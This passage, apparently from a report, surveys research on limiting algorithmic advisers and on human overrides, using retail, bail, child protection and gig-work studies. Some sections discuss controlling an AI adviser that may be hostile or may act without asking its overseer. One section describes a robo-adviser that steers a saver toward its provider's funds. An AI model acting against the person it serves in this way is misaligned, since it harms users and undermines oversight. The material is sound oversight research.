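The person setting the limits may not know whether an adviser's aims are roughly right or completely wrong. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, suggest limiting the adviser's information as well as its actions. They model a designer who uses an AI to choose which patients get a risky treatment. The AI may be trying either to help the designer or to do as much damage as possible. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer can't check individual choices but can count how many patients the AI treats, and so fixes that number.

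Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit. The designer is cautious, giving the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| What the AI may learn | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Nothing (no treatment) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who will benefit, but not who is sure not to | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With full information, a helpful AI treats exactly the 400 patients who benefit, and a hostile one treats 400 who don't. The designer would rather not use an AI that has full information. In the last row, the designer supplies only data that never put a patient's chance of benefit below one third. The data can still identify 150 patients who are certain to benefit. But if the AI is hostile, at least 50 of the 150 patients it treats will benefit, which limits the damage.

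The restriction is one-sided because most of these patients would not benefit, so the designer's fallback is to treat nobody. The AI is useful for finding exceptions, while evidence that a patient won't benefit mostly helps a hostile AI choose victims. In a group where treatment usually works, the designer should instead restrict evidence of success. Fudenberg and Liang also show that a cautious designer should use the AI first in groups where about half of patients benefit, because a single rule for everyone does worst there.

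The method is hard to apply because the designer must know how much the data could reveal without knowing what they do reveal. It also assumes that the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, whereas a robo-adviser that favours its provider's funds is neither. Still, some information is easy to withhold. A provider can steer a saver most profitably if it knows how large a mismatch she will tolerate, and a record of how rarely she logs in would help it guess. The right portfolio for her doesn't depend on that record, so keeping it from the software wouldn't harm her.

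### Cases that nobody foresaw

People have to set limits before they know what will happen. Suppose the supermarket chain forbids its software to schedule fewer than six people on a Saturday, so that it can't save money by overworking the cashiers. The rule works well until the council closes the street. Four people would then be enough, but the software has to schedule six even if the manager has told it about the closure.

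Green recognises the value of discretion, since social workers and other officials deal with policies whose goals conflict, and fixed rules can't adapt to new situations. If an algorithm leaves out something important, Green would add it or stop using the algorithm. That works when someone has already noticed the missing factor, but the street closure was a surprise.

The problem grows when AI agents pass tasks to one another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't trigger a fixed safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a chain of agents even when each acts within its limits. They want agents to stop and ask when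 a permitted request looks wrong in context. They also favour stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as making a trade, than on those that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

Supporters of limits can reply that a limit only has to do more good than harm on average, as the 20–80% band does even though it is wrong for clients who should hold everything in shares. A limit can also allow the adviser to go outside the range if a person approves. For example, the chain's software could propose four staff for the quiet Saturday and wait for the manager to agree. But each exception takes some of the manager's time, so the chain has to decide which cases deserve it.

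### Rationing a person's attention

One way is to give people a fixed number of overrides and let them choose when to use them. *Budgeting Discretion* works out how a sensible caseworker would do this. Each period, the standing rule gives a place in housing to the neediest household, though another household might benefit more from it. The caseworker sees the gain from overriding the rule and either uses an override or saves it. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later.

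Suppose the shop manager can override the software once in two days. On half of all days the software's decision is right, and on the other half an override gains $200 on average. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth $100 on average, so he should use it today if it would gain more than that. If every useful override gains $200, he uses it at the first opportunity. If nine in ten gain $50 and one in ten gains $1,550, the average is still $200, but he passes up a $50 gain today in case tomorrow's is larger. So a manager who rarely overrides the software might be guarding against rare, large losses rather than neglecting his work.

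The study compares this model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers then relied on their own judgement, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which offers more support but is scarce. In weeks after transitional housing had 4.4 more exits than usual (one standard deviation), the odds of sending a household to a shelter against the usual rule were 19% lower. This fits the model, since an override costs less when places are free. It also fits the simpler idea that people use whatever is available, and the researchers treat it only as a consistency check. They also found more overrides on Mondays, but a backlog of difficult weekend cases could explain that.

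The alternative is to let the adviser choose which cases to refer to a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that decides at each step whether to act or ask, while a person decides whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change an action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing it at that step.

Overman and Bayati prove that when an agent does better by acting than by asking, its choice to act can't make the person worse off, provided two conditions hold. The first is that the agent's incentives and the person's move together, which the designer can ensure by giving both the same score, including penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The second is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. When the scores are identical, the result is almost automatic, because whatever raises the agent's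 score also raises the person's.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the scores diverge. If each differs from a common score by at most κ per step, acting without asking can leave the person worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 144 simulated tasks in which an AI assistant had vague instructions, such as placing a user's first trade without being told what to buy or how much. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. At those rates, an ordering program with 10 risky lines out of 300 would refer about 21 lines to the shop manager, who could check them in under eleven minutes. However, the "human" in the test was also a language model, trained alongside the agent, and the researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky. In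 a real shop, the manager might be busy when the program asks, and the program might not recognise the risky lines.

With a budget of overrides, the person still has to check the advice to find the right cases to override. An adviser that asks removes most of that work, but only if its aims match the person's. A robo-adviser built to favour its provider's funds can't be relied on to ask about the trades that the saver would want to stop. When aims differ in this way, a band that applies whether or not the software asks is safer.

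### Who sets the limits

Setting limits in advance gives control to whoever sets them. The saver knows her own plans, but may find choosing a sensible band as hard as choosing a portfolio. Her provider could choose one easily, but would have a reason to make it wide enough to allow its tilt. A supermarket chain can impose a staffing limit in every shop at once, though it doesn't bear the inconvenience of a bad shift. The vendor of an AI system has already fixed some of the system's priorities in training.

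A newer dispute is about agents that act inside a person's online accounts. The saver might use her own AI agent to log in to her pension, read each trade notice and object to trades she wouldn't want. That could greatly reduce her checking and override costs, but only if the provider lets the agent in. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user may let software do what she is already allowed to do by hand, and they compare three arrangements.

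If the platform decides which agents to admit, it can protect its security and other people's privacy. But it can also shut out an agent after the user and the agent's maker have spent time and money adapting it to the platform. Expecting this, they invest less. If the user decides, that risk is smaller, but the agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu prefer certification. The platform would have to admit any agent that met set standards, including the user's permission, a way to withdraw it, records for auditing and limits on data use. It could refuse any others.

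| Who decides | Loss compared with the best possible outcome |
|---|---|
| The platform | 19.5% |
| The user | 17.5% |
| The platform, except for certified agents | 9.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed values, and Zhang and Xu don't present them as estimates for any real market. Certification outperformed both alternatives in only about 17% of the range of standards they tried. Laxer standards left too much risk, and stricter ones cost agents' makers too much to meet. Even the best standard required more investment than an agent's maker would choose without further incentives, such as a subsidy.

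The answer also depends on the platform. Zhang and Xu model two cases, one based on Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents and the other on a dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. In the shopping case, user control does better than platform control, because an agent that compares prices mainly affects the person using it. In the messaging case, the two do about equally well, because an agent that reads one person's messages also reads what friends and colleagues wrote to them.

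Like any other limit set in advance, certification has to allow for changes that are hard to specify beforehand. Zhang and Xu note that agents' abilities, platforms' designs and security threats all change in this way, so certifiers would have to keep revising their standards. They also warn that a needlessly costly standard, or one that a platform controls without outside review, could keep out the agents it was meant to admit. A pension provider that wrote the standard for savers' agents could make it as hard as before for savers to object to its trades.

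## Do managers and officials override in the right cases?

Some people want decisions left to whichever of the human or the tool decides better, and they expect overrides to make decisions worse. Others want humans to keep the power to override, and they expect overrides to catch errors. Field studies from shops, warehouses, courts and child protection agencies give each side some support. Nearly all of these studies are of tools that score, forecast or optimise, not language models.

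### Why simple comparisons mislead

A fair test of a manager's overrides compares his decisions with the software's decisions in the same cases. Suppose a shop manager changes the software's forecast of customer numbers on ten Saturdays a year and accepts it on the other 42. His own forecasts miss by 60 customers on average, while the forecasts he accepts miss by 20. Comparing those two averages makes his overrides look harmful because he steps in only on unusual days. The software would have missed by 120 on those days, so his changes halved the error.

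A company can make that comparison for a forecast, because it has the software's original figure on record and later learns how many customers came. For many other decisions, half of the comparison is missing. For example, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have turned up in court.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 12%, if the other 20 would all have behaved, to 32%, if none of them would have. The judge's own rate is 15%, which falls within that range, so we can't tell from the records who chose better. A strict judge will also usually have a lower failure rate among released defendants than a lenient one, even if both rank defendants in the same order, so a low rate may reflect caution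 rather than skill.

The most convincing studies avoid these problems by blocking some overrides at random or by using the random assignment of cases to officials.

### Hiring and stock

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), an early business study, looked at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. An earlier version of the paper, which used the test's gradual introduction across 131 locations, found that new workers stayed about 15% longer once their employer used the test.

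The researchers couldn't observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers instead of applicants. If managers overruled the test because they knew more about the applicants, the hires of those who overruled it most should have stayed longest. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those hires left sooner. But managers chose how often to overrule the test, and those who did so often may also have run workplaces that people were keen to leave.

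A field experiment at a car parts retailer had more mixed results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised profits on products in the growth stage and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has years of sales data for an old brake pad and very little for a new part, while a merchant may know something about both. Similarly, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an undated summary of work with a large retailer's data, reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when stakeholders put pressure on managers.

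A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. According to the appendix, the data covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products.

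One possible explanation for both results is that merchants are good at knowing when demand will change but poor at working out how to respond. Correcting the forecast lets them use that knowledge while the algorithm works out the response. The shop manager would likewise enter "street closed" rather than rewrite the roster. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts do not necessarily increase profits. A company that judged its merchants by forecast accuracy could therefore discourage changes that earn it money.

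Timing is another common reason for overrides. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and suggests that behavioural biases may be responsible. That may be right, but managers in the 2010 supermarket study may have moved orders to spare their staff on busy days, and such changes would also look like mistakes in a study that measured only stock levels.

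### Blocking overrides at random

The most direct evidence on the value of overrides comes from Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm there sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each know one part of the fashion market, can then cut the price further. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that these overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

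The company ran two experiments in which it blocked the managers' price cuts for randomly chosen groups of products. Managers didn't know about the first experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour. To limit the risk to the business, it covered only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance, based on a comparison of the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's. The second experiment covered all kinds of overrides.

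| Effect of blocking overrides | Worst-looking half (32,897 products, 15 days) | All overrides (13 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The profit figure in the first experiment starts from a small base, because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices. Even so, the managers were clearly discounting too much, partly because they set the same discount in every country. A manager who saw boots selling badly in one market cut the price in every market, while the algorithm could set a different price in each.

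In the second experiment, blocking the better-looking half of overrides reduced profit, so those overrides had been making the company money. Blocking the worse-looking half seemed to raise profit, but the increase was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company can predict which overrides will do badly and block only those.

Managers sometimes cut prices to clear stock that would otherwise sell for even less at the end of the season, and the two-week experiments were too short to measure that benefit. A filter of this kind would also be risky for the shop manager. Software without data on the street closure would predict that a smaller order loses money, and would block the override he is there to make. Zalando's results show that the filter works on average, but it could still fail when a manager has unusual news.

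### Learning from overrides

In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

The researchers distinguish two causes of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the software doesn't, perhaps that a coat folds smaller than its listed size, and so has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement. Even if the software's plan is the best in theory, it may then waste time because the packer tries it, gives up and fetches a larger box.

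Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. On the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time fell by 4.5%. The company got this gain by treating overrides as evidence that some of its instructions were impractical, without forbidding overrides or making them harder. This result is a reason to record overrides even where most of them do harm.

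### Bail judges

Judges' bail decisions show how much people using the same tool can differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. The tool, a simple points system, scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

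To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned judges more or less by chance, so the researchers could compare judges who saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 90% see a failure rate of 15%, and judges who release 95% see 16%. Extending that trend suggests a failure rate of 17% if everyone in the group were released, whether by a judge or by the algorithm. The researchers repeated this for different score cut-offs and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

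This method depends on extending the line correctly, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of drawing it. Without random assignment, their estimate of the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what they assumed about detained defendants.

On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with releasing the same number of people by the algorithm's score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

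The better judges overrode about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Experience and political affiliation made little difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

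The figures indicate that about six of the court's 62 judges improve on the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. This makes it hard for the court to let only the better judges override.

Other priorities probably don't explain the judges' decisions. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes or only missed court dates. Judges elsewhere who can legitimately weigh other things, such as a defendant's job or children, might look worse on this measure than they are.

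### Child protection

The strongest evidence that officials can catch an adviser's errors comes from a software fault in the Allegheny County tool that Xu discusses. Since August 2016, the tool has scored reports of child maltreatment from 1 to 20. For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the hotline's staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

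Staff were less likely to go along with the tool when its score was wrong, so they were not following it blindly. This held even when overriding was harder. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

The staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history would have seemed odd. However, many of the errors were small, and the researchers judged the staff's decisions against the score the model should have shown, not against what later happened to the child. The study shows that the staff noticed a malfunction, but not that they make better decisions than a tool that works properly.

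Grimon and Mills (2025) come closer to showing that in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. In a random selection of cases, the teams could consult a score for the risk that the child would end up in foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases.

When the algorithm's score was available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards, though the teams investigated about the same share of families. Investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but not towards those with the highest scores. The score estimated how much danger a child was in, but Grimon and Mills think the teams also considered how much good a visit would do. A family with a long record may already get regular visits, while a family with a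 moderate score may need one urgently because a violent partner has just moved in. Meeting notes support this, as teams with the score seem to have talked more about family structure and recent changes.

The trial compared teams with the tool to teams without it, and showed directly that the tool improved the teams' decisions. It could not directly test whether teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have alone, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone. Grimon and Mills used two methods to estimate how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that the teams probably did better.

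It is hard to say exactly why these social workers did well when most of the bail judges did badly. The social workers had a fresh allegation that the score left out, and colleagues to debate it with. The judges mostly decided alone, from a written report, before hearings that usually lasted less than five minutes. Knowing what went into the score can't fully explain the difference, because the judges were trained in the scoring system and had a list of its inputs.

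### College counselling

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly whether people use private information. It analyses the logs of 5,269 meetings that five counsellors held during a trial at Georgia State University that began in 2016. Software flagged students at risk of failing, and the counsellors met them and chose what to do. The counsellors weren't reversing the software's decisions, so the study is better evidence about what people know than about overriding.

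The researchers compared students who looked the same in the university's data and tested whether counsellors had chosen different help for those who later did well than for those who later did badly. If so, the counsellors must have been responding to something outside the data. The researchers found this pattern for five kinds of help, which made up about two thirds of everything the counsellors did. The counsellors' notes mention money worries, personal circumstances and career plans, none of which the software had.

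Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. A counsellor who sends students to tutoring when they admit they are lost will pass even if the tutoring does nothing, because those students are more likely to fail. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can never establish expertise without an experiment. An experiment did test the programme as a whole, and graduation rose by 7% after six years. But Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions to see significant benefits, and the trial can't show how much of its success came from the counsellors' judgement.

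### Accurate predictions, badly used

People with useful knowledge and a good adviser can still combine the two badly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and the two together. The combination did best in only 16 of the articles.

In a 2023 radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their decisions on average. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) attributes this mainly to overconfidence and correlation neglect, or treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were separate.

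Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and the AI's estimate is also 70%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance is still 70%. If she treats them as independent evidence about a disease that half of such patients have, she arrives at about 84%, and may order a treatment she would otherwise have withheld. Overconfidence harms her decisions when she and the AI disagree, because she then gives her own reading too much weight. The AI's predictions did help when the radiologists also had contextual information, as Angelova and colleagues note. That fits the findings from child protection, where the people involved had something of their own to add.

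Better training might reduce these errors, but changing the recommendations can also work. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the software had data on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A perfectly rational decision-maker with only the participants' information, or only the software's, would have been right 76% of the time.

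The standard version of the software recommended hiring any personality type in which at least half of the applicants were good. But the engineers, whom participants already knew to hire, raised the average for one type that was mostly bad in the other two jobs. A second version left the engineers out of its calculations, so it gave wrong advice about some of them, which participants were expected to overrule. Two more versions gave no recommendation for personality types where participants could do better by relying on the job.

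| Software's recommendations | Right decisions | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate across all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most accurate for sales and communications | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Most accurate across all applicants, with some left blank | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Most accurate for sales and communications, with some left blank | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The version with the best results would have done worse than the standard one if participants had always followed its advice. They overrode it more often than the standard one, and mostly in the right cases. A company that chose its software by testing it without users, or by looking for a low override rate, would have chosen the standard version.

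The designers' task was easy in the experiment because they knew exactly what participants knew. Participants could also see a chart of how job and personality type related to quality. The shop's software supplier, by contrast, has little idea what the manager knows about next Saturday.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also examines whether designers should report a plain probability or build the user's priorities into the advice. Plain probabilities generally preserve more information, and people with different priorities can use them, but they have to apply them properly. If an unsold tray of sandwiches costs a shop manager $1 and a missed sale costs him $3, he should order an extra tray whenever the chance of selling it is above 25%. If he sees "40%" and crosses the tray off, he is overriding good advice because he has the wrong cut-off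 in mind. Gans shows that when using probabilities takes enough mental effort, advice with the priorities built in can work better.

### Image and blame

So far the errors have been honest ones. People also override, or decline to, because of how it will look.

Almog had 220 Americans identify 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of the AI with other people's.

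This led them to switch to the AI's answer in about 39.5% of rounds instead of 44%, and their final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog calculates that the answers they kept in place of the AI's were right only about 25% of the time. These people were dealing with a stranger they would never meet again. A manager whose boss can see how often he accepts the software's figures has more reason to show he earns his salary.

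Fear of blame often leads officials to follow a recommendation instead of overriding it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning more about the defendants. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

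Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny reduced overrides without noticeably improving decisions. Voters are probably more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble.

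These findings make override rates even harder to interpret, since the same manager might override more when his boss is watching for laziness and less when she is looking for someone to blame. If a company investigates only failed overrides, managers are safest if they never override. The company could reduce this problem by also reviewing bad results from advice that managers accepted.

### Conditions that favour useful overrides

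The evidence for overriding is strongest when people have relevant information that the tool lacks. Merchants did better with new products, for which the tool had little data, and the social workers had a fresh allegation that the score didn't include. But extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome and the person can tell that it does. Most of the bail judges had the same reports as their better colleagues, but using them made their decisions worse.

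It also matters whether people save their overrides for cases in which they know more than the adviser. Overriding rarely doesn't ensure this. Alibaba's packers changed only 5.8% of instructions and still lost time, while participants in the hiring experiment did best in groups that overrode about a quarter of the advice. A company can check how well its managers choose by having them pick a reason for each override, such as "local event" or "looks too high", and comparing the results by reason. If overrides for local events improve results and those based on hunches don't, it can ask managers to override more often for local events and less often on hunches.

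Feedback plausibly helps people override in the right cases, but there is less evidence for this. The judges could never see how the people they detained would have behaved, so they had little chance to discover that their overrides were doing harm. Merchants can see what sold, yet they still lost money on mature products, so feedback alone doesn't prevent bad overrides. None of these studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. For the shop manager, useful feedback would be a weekly list of his figure, the software's figure and actual sales, including for products where he left the software's figure alone. Without those products, the list would show him his bad overrides but not the cases where he should have overridden the software and didn't.

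### A trial that varies the override cost

None of these studies shows how the quality of decisions changes when overriding becomes slightly easier or harder. Zalando's experiments compared ordinary overriding with none at all. In Allegheny County, overriding was harder for the cases with the highest scores, but those cases also differed from the rest in other ways.

A supermarket chain could test whether managers override in the right cases by making overriding harder in some shops than in others, chosen at random, while keeping the software and the information on the screen the same. Managers could change an order with one tap in some shops, but would have to type a reason in others and get their area manager's approval in the rest. Assigning whole shops is better than assigning single order lines, because a manager who needs approval to change the yoghurt order may also stop checking the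 milk order.

The table shows what such a trial might find for every 1,000 order lines. All of the figures are invented.

| | One tap | Written reason | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Total gain from overrides | $100 | $120 | $60 |
| Average gain per override | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Cost of staff time | $0 | $18 | $40 |
| Net gain | $100 | $102 | $20 |

The average override is worth most when it needs approval, so a company that looked only at the overrides people made would choose to require approval, which is the worst arrangement. The trial would show the value of the overrides that people gave up. Asking for a reason deters managers from making 40 overrides that would have lost $20 in total. Requiring approval deters them from making another 40 that would have gained $60. Once the chain counts staff time, requiring one tap and requiring a written reason are worth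 almost the same.

To measure these gains, the chain would also have to block a small random share of overrides in every shop, as Zalando did. Otherwise it couldn't tell how the software's original order would have turned out. Managers should enter the figure they want before they see what the change will require, so that the chain can record the overrides they abandon. To separate the effects of effort and blame, it could hide the managers' names from head office in half of the shops in each group. The trial should last at least several months, since people's attention to the software may fade.

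Rationing is another way to discourage overrides, and the chain could test a fixed weekly allowance in the same way. In courts and child protection, it would be hard to justify randomly making it harder for someone to correct a mistake. A trial there could make overriding easier for some teams, for example by dropping the need for a supervisor's approval, and change nothing for the rest.

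## What it costs workers to contest an automated manager

Unlike the shop manager, the cashier can't change the software's roster herself. Her employer chose the software and set its objective, but she bears much of the preference mismatch, as late shifts, missed targets or a bad score. She may have no right to override the software's decisions. At best she can contest one, which means persuading someone with the power to change it to review it.

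The burden of contesting a decision works much like an override cost, because a worker will put up with any mismatch that is easier to accept than to contest. But her employer largely determines that burden by deciding how much to tell her, whom she can write to and how long a reply takes. The employer also saves money when appeals are rare, since it needs fewer people to handle them. Her main alternative is to quit, which helps only if she can find another job.

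### How common the tools are

The OECD's survey of managers in six countries also reports figures by type of tool. These are more useful here because a tool that evaluates workers can harm them more than one that assigns tasks.

| Firms with at least one tool to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
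| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool for punishing poor performance and 23% had one for rewarding good performance. American firms also combine more tools, with over three quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15 on the OECD's list.

Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. Some cited unclear accountability and decisions they couldn't follow, and 27% thought the tools did too little to protect workers' physical and mental health. Almost 90% said their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, and nearly two thirds of firms consulted workers. The OECD says more research is needed on whether these safeguards work.

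All of this evidence comes from managers, who may not know what happens to a worker who complains. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries, conducted in 2024 and 2025. Over 90% used digital devices at work, so most jobs could now produce the data that monitoring tools need.

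### A suspended account, from notice to appeal

A hypothetical courier delivers meals through an app and earns $100 a day. Several of her customers live above an underground car park, where her phone loses its signal. The software has no record that she reached them, and on Monday it suspends her account for suspected fraud.

| Step | What it costs her | Who could lower the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | A wasted trip into town before she learns why no orders are coming | The platform, by notifying her at once |
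| Learning the reason | Messages to a help desk, and guesses from other couriers online | The platform, by naming the deliveries in question |
| Collecting evidence | Hours finding messages and location records, some of them inside the locked account | The platform, by leaving her records open |
| Reaching someone who can decide | Days without pay | The platform, by hiring reviewers, or legislators, by setting a deadline |
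| Making her case | Time, nerve and perhaps a translator | A union, by helping her or speaking for her |
| Going to court or a regulator | Legal fees and possibly years of waiting | Courts and regulators, by taking group complaints |
| Going back to work | Fear that the app will offer her fewer orders | Legislators, by making the platform prove that it didn't retaliate |

Delay can make an appeal pointless even when she has a good case. Suppose she needs 20 working days to find equally good work elsewhere, the appeal takes $150 worth of her time, and she has an even chance of winning. If the app doesn't pay her for the days she lost, appealing is worth

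0.5 × $100 × (20 − days until the answer) − $150.

| Working days until the answer | Value of appealing |
|---|---|
| 2 | $750 |
| 10 | $350 |
| 17 | $0 |
| 20 | −$150 |

If a successful appeal also included back pay, it would be worth $850 to the worker however long it took, although she would still have to pay her rent in the meantime. Fear of retaliation discourages appeals. If she expects an appeal to cost her $400 in lost orders later, she won't file one that takes ten days.

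Wrongful suspensions do not seem rare. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, where they both work. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the shares could be lower among platform workers in general.

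Workers have less reason to contest smaller decisions because little is at stake in each. If the app wrongly marks an order as late and deducts $4, disputing it isn't worth an hour of the courier's time. If this happens to 5,000 couriers once a week, the company withholds $20,000 a week and may never receive a complaint. Workers can also be penalised for refusing work. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe, because turning them down could lower their ratings. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts, which had penalised couriers for missing work even when they were ill or on strike.

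### Explaining a number to a manager

Most employees have a manager nearby who can correct the record, which should make it easy to contest. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied how this works in Amazon's US warehouses. Starting in September 2020, they followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse.

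The workers scan every item they handle, and the software calculates their hourly rate from the scans. It counts a gap of more than about three to five minutes as "time off task", whether the worker has wandered off or the scanner has logged them out. The worker then has to explain the gap to a manager, who can clear the record or enforce it. One worker said that managers sometimes believed his account of a 20-minute gap and sometimes gave him a verbal warning. Another said the system had recorded her as being on a break for an hour while she was working. She got out of trouble because she had a decent relationship with her managers, and she thought others might not.

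To contest a decision in these warehouses, workers must, among other things, stay on good terms with their boss. Cheon and Erickson found that workers considered their managers less predictable than the software.

Many workers avoid arguing with a manager by using what they call tricks. If the software sends someone on a long route between scattered items, he can log out for five minutes and will probably get a better route when he logs back in. Two friends at neighbouring stations can scan an item for each other during toilet breaks. These unofficial overrides take less effort than an argument, but they leave no record that the route was impractical or the time limit too short, so the company can't learn from them the way Alibaba learned from its packers.

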